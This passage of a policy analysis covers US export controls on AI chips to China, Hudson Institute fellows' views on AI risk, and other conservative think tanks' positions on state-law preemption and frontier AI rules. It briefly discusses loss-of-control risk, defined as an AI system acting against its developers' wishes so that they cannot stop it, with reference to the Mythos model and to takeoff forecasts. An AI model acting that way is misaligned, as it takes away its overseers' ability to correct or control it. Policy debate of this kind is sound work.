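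Much of what Feith asked for on remote access and subsidiaries is therefore now in force. Enforcing those rules will be harder, because a seller has to find out who its customer's customers are, and a Chinese company can rent chips through an intermediary.

BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS issues such rules. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from China (Schifrin, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). So Feith's complaint about weak enforcement at Commerce has support in the administration as well as in Congress.

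The rule also followed a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Officials also reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, though this is unproven. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later, and on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but that his company had complied with the controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Feith had cited a Bloomberg report on Megaspeed in a footnote to his testimony, five months before the resignation.

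### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that export controls push Chinese companies toward Chinese suppliers and so strengthen the rival Washington fears. One critic is Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he points to a $47 billion Chinese state fund for semiconductors, launched in May 2024, and to Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy from Nvidia.

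Feith replies that China came to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, high-speed rail and drones even though the US had no comparable controls on them. He says Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022 and is struggling to achieve it in AI chips because the controls deny it tools, knowledge and time. He argues that selling China more chips would subsidize that effort.

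His examples show that China pursues self-sufficiency with or without controls, but not that controls leave its pace unchanged. Nury Turkel, then a Hudson senior fellow, wrote in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* in 2025 that China had accelerated domestic chip production in response to American restrictions. He noted that the Commerce Department had said Huawei could not make 7-nanometer chips, a fairly advanced type, in large numbers for its phones. Huawei went on to sell at least 30 million of the phones. Turkel concluded that American analysts had apparently misjudged both China's commitment and its abilities.

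Four months after Washington approved H200 sales to China, no chips had arrived. If controls were the main reason China turned to domestic chips, the American offer to sell should have brought buyers back. The lack of deliveries counts against the idea that looser rules would now restore China's dependence on Nvidia. But it doesn't show what China would have done without the earlier controls, which may be why Beijing decided not to rely on American suppliers.

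Both claims can be true, because controls can make China try harder while keeping its results worse. So far the performance and production estimates support Feith on results, but they cover only 2026 and 2027. If China learns to build the machines it cannot buy, the controls will have delayed China but made it a stronger competitor later. Nobody has good evidence yet on how long it would take China to learn this.

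### What controls cost American companies

Huang argued for years that export controls damage American technological leadership. Turkel explained that Nvidia, AMD and Intel use income from foreign sales to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Controls that cut sales too far could therefore weaken the companies they are supposed to protect.

Restricting sales to China has a real cost. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reported, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so allies would bear part of the cost of the MATCH Act. The act would also restrict sales by Tokyo Electron, a Hudson donor.

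Feith answers that market share in Chinese chip sales is the wrong measure. American companies also sell cloud services, AI models and applications, and a Chinese competitor with more Nvidia chips could train better models and sell its own systems to other countries. This is a good reason to look beyond Nvidia's accounts. But he doesn't estimate how much revenue Nvidia would lose or what that money would have paid for, so his testimony doesn't establish that the gain from restricting sales is larger than the loss. When other customers are waiting for every chip Nvidia can supply, it can sell them the chips China would have bought, and its research budget loses little.

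### Do the controls have to keep growing?

Mueller also objects that controls on compute "cannot work without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. The record supports him on this. The government restricted chips in 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023. By November 2026 its rules also covered data centers around the world that serve Chinese customers, and most chip shipments to five more countries. Morrison Foerster also describes an uneven but steady expansion since October 2022.

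Feith does not answer this objection directly. He calls the six bills "interlocking and complementary", each closing a different gap, which comes close to conceding that a limit on chip sales does not work alone. He also treats smuggling as a sign that the policy is "biting", because people would not smuggle chips they could easily buy. But smuggling may account for a third of China's compute, so it is also evidence that many chips are getting past the controls.

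Governments often revise tax and sanctions laws as people find ways around them, so the expansion of export controls doesn't prove that they have failed. But each expansion covers more companies and countries that have done nothing wrong, and supporters need to weigh that burden against the benefits.

### Where Turkel and Feith differ

Turkel worried about those costs more than Feith does, but he still wanted strict enforcement, partly because China uses AI to monitor and detain Uyghurs. He called for larger fines, rewards for whistleblowers, checks on chips after delivery, and criminal liability and permanent trade bans for American companies that help evade the rules. He also wanted to extend American jurisdiction to AI chips made anywhere with US tools or software.

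At the same time, Turkel thought the Biden administration's broad rules went too far. The Diffusion Rule put only 18 countries in its least restricted group and capped shipments to most others, including some NATO members. He feared that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei, giving Beijing more influence without reducing China's own access. He preferred controls that targeted known offenders and had the agreement of allies.

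Feith also saw good reasons to drop the Diffusion Rule, so he and Turkel agree on more than their emphasis suggests. They differ mainly over how much leakage to tolerate. Turkel advised policymakers to assume that some technology would reach China and to stay ahead by investing more in research, while Feith wants Congress to close each route. Turkel's proposals are not fully consistent, since jurisdiction over every chip made with American tools would be about as broad as the rules he criticized.

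The November rule will test Turkel's warning about third countries. He named Malaysia among the resale hubs that needed closer scrutiny. American companies are exempt from the rule and can keep building data centers there, but local companies in Malaysia or Brazil now need a license for the same chips. If many of them start buying from Huawei, the rule will have had the effect Turkel feared. Huawei's small output makes that unlikely to happen on a large scale soon.

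## Where do Hudson fellows stand on AI risk and regulation, compared with other conservative think tanks?

Hudson fellows have written far more about what China might do with AI than about whether AI itself could be dangerous. "AI risk" can mean that a hostile government uses AI for repression or war. It can also mean misuse, in which criminals, terrorists or states use AI to break into computers or make biological weapons, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. These risks call for different remedies. Keeping chips from China may slow Chinese surveillance, for example, but it doesn't help an American company control its own models.

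### China, misuse and loss of control

Hudson fellows have said a lot about China's use of AI. In his June testimony, Feith told senators that AI makes state power "personalized". A government can combine a person's voice recordings, location, purchases and medical records, then track or coerce that person individually, which twentieth-century dictators could not do on a large scale. He feared that Beijing would build such systems without legal restraints and export them. He saw the same change in warfare, and cited Israel's strikes on dozens of individual Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 12-day war in 2025.

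Fellows have also written about the misuse of AI, usually by China. Sobolik (2025), in *Pathogen as Policy*, warned that AI is making gene editing much more precise and that China could engineer a virus to target some ethnic groups and spare its own people. He cited Chinese military scholars who discuss "ethnic-specific genetic weapons", an unlicensed laboratory run by Chinese nationals that officials found in Reedley, California, and the 2025 prosecution of two Chinese nationals over a smuggled crop fungus. These cases show military interest and weak American oversight, but not that China has such a weapon or that one would work.

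Sobolik's proposals include sanctions on Chinese biotechnology companies, limits on American dealings with them, wider virus monitoring at airports and more domestic vaccine production. Monitoring and vaccines would help against any outbreak, but none of his proposals would stop an AI model from helping a terrorist design a pathogen.

Before joining Hudson, Drexel wrote a report for CNAS (2024) with Caleb Withers on how AI could enable bioterrorism and new kinds of bioweapon. Hudson supported ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast episode on AI and hacking, but its guests, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, are former officials and not Hudson fellows.

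Hudson fellows appear to have published almost nothing on loss of control over AI. Before Drexel joined Hudson, he and his CNAS colleague Hannah Kelley warned in *Foreign Affairs* that China was risking an AI catastrophe. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, a newsletter writer who signs himself Joe inferred from their argument that restricting China's access to chips may make an AI disaster less likely. Export controls would then serve a safety purpose as well as a strategic one, but they would not restrain the American companies that build the most powerful models.

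### Drexel's three models

Drexel (2026) has come closer than any other Hudson fellow to giving a general view of AI's dangers. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, published in the newsletter AI Frontiers on 30 June 2026, he asked how the rivalry between the United States and China will decide which moral and political values AI spreads. He thinks American leaders usually assume one of three answers without examining it.

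He calls the most common one "breakaway dominance". On this view, the country that masters AI first gains so much power that its values spread by themselves, as British law, language and institutions spread after the industrial revolution. If so, the United States only needs to move faster than China and has little reason to think about what values its AI promotes.

In Drexel's "encoded values" model, values are built into the technology. Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and Chinese companies sell cheap models and surveillance equipment for "smart cities" in developing countries. Drexel thinks American companies pay more attention to ethics and safety than Chinese ones, but he calls much of this window dressing. He also says American AI may already do democracy more harm than good, through deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that promote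 extreme content.

The last model, "emergent control regimes", refers to the rules and institutions that rival powers gradually build to manage a dangerous technology. Drexel dismisses most current proposals, such as meetings of scientists or joint US–China testing of AI models, as idealistic. He sees better prospects for rules on autonomous weapons, AI-assisted human gene editing and AI in high-risk industries. A country that proposes workable rules also gains influence over their content.

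Drexel accepts that all three can happen at once in different areas of AI. He complains that Washington focuses almost entirely on breakaway dominance, which he considers the least likely.

Drexel's main historical evidence is the atomic bomb. Many of its developers expected a lasting American advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years. He believes diplomacy then did more than superiority to defeat the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look responsible, and drew the Soviets into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Later arms control treaties limited the number of weapons but left the United States free to improve their quality.

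The analogy supports his claim that rivals can agree on limits when it suits both of them, but it is less helpful on how they would check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles and track uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied by anyone who has it. Private companies also own most of the leading AI systems, whereas governments controlled the bombs.

Drexel's other example, the internet, fits the encoded-values model poorly. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance. Drexel concludes that a technology preserves its makers' values only if someone keeps defending them. But the same history suggests that a determined government could strip American values out of American AI, however carefully developers put them in.

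Drexel proposes a president's council or congressional commission on democratic AI, modeled on George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. It would bring together people with different views to work out what AI should do for citizens of a democracy. He thinks a clearer goal would also build support for stopping American companies from helping China's surveillance industry and for working with countries such as India on cheaper alternatives to Chinese AI.

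An advisory council would be a modest first step toward the contest Drexel describes, but it could only make recommendations, while Chinese regulators can give orders. Drexel does not say which values the council should favor or how its conclusions would reach the companies that train the models.

### Is a decisive lead really unlikely?

Drexel gives two reasons for doubting breakaway dominance. First, he wrote that even many optimistic researchers were increasingly skeptical of a "takeoff", in which an AI system becomes better and faster than people at improving AI, so that each version speeds up work on the next. His second reason is that Chinese labs trail American ones by only a few months, at far lower cost.

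His account of expert opinion looked doubtful even at the time. In June 2026 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a proposed policy framework. The first paragraph of that framework introduces "recursive self-improvement", AI that builds better AI, and all the framework's later claims depend on it. The institute noted that there is no agreed way to measure such improvement.

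The evidence since then has gone against him. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that the software tasks models can complete were doubling in length about every 3.6 months. That month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development.

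This is not a takeoff yet. People still supervise the research, and Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models. But forecasters have moved toward the scenario Drexel set aside, and policymakers can no longer treat it as a remote possibility.

His point about Chinese labs has held up better. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute's technology center, says a Chinese developer released a model in June that may match one of Anthropic's best at cybersecurity. The developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips.

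The two reasons are linked, though. A lead of a few months matters little when progress is steady, but if AI starts to speed up its own development, the leader could pull much further ahead in that time, especially with far more computing power. Drexel's case against a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on his doubt about a takeoff. If he is wrong, the risk of losing control also becomes more urgent, because people would have less time to notice and correct a system's faults.

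### Feith on Mythos and light regulation

Feith addressed domestic regulation only briefly, in reply to the charge that strict export controls contradict light regulation at home. He said they do not. "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," he told the committee, arguing that free enterprise has never required the United States to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers.

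Feith supported this by citing Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He called it a warning of how powerful AI-assisted hacking could become, and expected "Mythos-like" moments in biology too. He concluded that China must not get the means to build such models.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) drew a different lesson from Mythos. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, they argued that policymakers should treat the model mainly as evidence about loss of control rather than misuse. On that reading, denying chips to China does not address the main problem, because the model that caused the alarm was American.

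For chips, Feith's two positions are consistent. An exporter can sell a processor freely in Texas and still need a license to sell it in Shanghai, because the danger Feith has in mind depends on the buyer. His rocket comparison helps his case less than it appears to, because the United States does not regulate rockets lightly at home. A private company needs a federal license to launch one.

The two positions are harder to combine when applied to models. On 12 June, the day after Feith testified, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.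 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the result practically a blanket ban, although the order in theory still allowed US citizens to use the models.

Feith had not asked for such an order, and the government soon lifted it. But the order showed how an export control can become a severe domestic regulation when the product is software with users everywhere. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, criticized the ban, arguing that officials had overstated the added risk and ignored the underlying problem that much commercial software has exploitable flaws.

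The administration has also moved away from light-touch regulation. Chris McGuire, whose chip estimates Feith used, told ChinaTalk that the release of Mythos caused a "sea change" in Washington. He said a presidential order on AI had set up a safety regime that was voluntary in name but effectively mandatory.

Supporters of light regulation often reply that domestic rules would slow American companies while China races ahead, an argument that an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls a fallacy. Beijing regulates its AI companies too, though largely for political control, as Drexel's account of Chinese rules on "socialist values" confirms. Strict controls abroad and few rules at home are a consistent policy if China is the only danger. But if American criminals can misuse a model, or its developer can lose control of it, Feith would need to explain which domestic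 safeguards a light touch allows. In his testimony, he proposes measures against model theft and insecure Chinese equipment in American data centers, but no safety rules for the models.

### State AI laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Preemption returned in 2026 in a draft Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the proposal, StateScoop reported in *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption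 proposal*.

Hudson appears to have issued no paper or statement for or against preemption. It also did not sign Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a 28 January letter to Congress from more than 40 organizations, mostly conservative or free-market groups but also several technology trade associations. The signatories ask for a temporary override while Congress writes a national framework. They warn that conflicting state rules would raise prices, burden startups most, and let a few large states set policy for everyone.

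Hudson's absence from the letter does not mean that its fellows oppose preemption. The institute has a rule against taking positions on particular policies, so it would not normally sign such a letter. The American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation did not sign either.

Hudson's work has still been cited in the debate. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) argued for preemption and said that a national framework was crucial in what some call an "AI Cold War" with China. His footnote for the phrase cites a 2024 magazine article by Hudson historian Arthur Herman. Feith uses the same rivalry to argue for export controls. Wanting to beat China therefore doesn't settle whether U.S. states should be able to regulate AI.

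### Other think tanks on the right

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is closest to Hudson on chips, though its scholars also speak for themselves. Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Another AEI commentary, *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), treats Jensen Huang as a supporter of China's AI ambitions and asks whether that support will return with him. AEI's technology center is more skeptical of controls. It argues in an article that restricting American chips cannot solve the problem alone if China can train a powerful hacking model on its own chips.

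The Heritage Foundation's Daniel Cochrane opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. In *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, Cochrane (2025) argued that it would stop states from enforcing common-sense safeguards just as AI began to upend American society. He wants to protect Americans from technology companies at home, a subject Hudson's China specialists rarely discuss.

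Cato is libertarian and R Street favors free markets, so neither is conservative in the way Heritage is. Writers for Cato worry most about excessive regulation. For example, a September post featuring the journalist Rikki Schlott is titled *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londoño (2026) expects the president to veto heavy regulation and sees a chance for a lighter federal law that addresses the main concerns.

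Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who also writes for Cato, rejects predictions of both doom and utopia. *The AI Future* (Frazier, 2026) calls for pilot programs, mandatory reviews and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them. These measures would let governments drop a bad rule quickly, but they are a poor defense against a disaster that happens before the first review. In 2025, he and Thierer wrote an article urging Congress to take preemption seriously.

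Thierer, of R Street, has the most detailed plan. Under it, Congress would override state rules on the most powerful models, because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would oversee the models' safety and security, with more money and authority if it needs them. Congress could add light rules on transparency or liability. States could still use their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who use AI to do harm.

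Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank focused on technology, proposed a similar bargain in 2025. Under his plan, a federal law would override some state AI rules, and the largest developers would have to publish their safety plans. American Compass, a populist group that favors protecting American industry over free trade, supports the three chip bills in the defense package.

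The table lists the views of named authors where an organization has no single position. A dash means the works discussed here do not make the position clear.

| Organization | Chip sales to China | Preemption | Frontier AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson | Feith: much tighter controls | No known position | Feith: a light touch at home |
| AEI | Scissors and Wong: close the loopholes | — | — |
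| Heritage | — | Cochrane: against the 2025 ban on state laws | — |
| Cato (libertarian) | — | Frazier: for | Londoño: light federal law; Frazier: rules that expire |
| R Street (free-market) | — | Thierer: for | Thierer: federal oversight, perhaps transparency rules |
| Foundation for American Innovation | — | Ball: for, in part | Ball: published safety plans |
| American Compass (populist) | For the three chip bills | — | — |

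Hudson is hawkish on China but does not offer detailed proposals for regulating American AI. Feith and Drexel both expect AI to transform the balance of world power, but neither says which federal office should check the most powerful models or what Congress might require of their developers. Thierer specifies both, although he is a critic of regulation.
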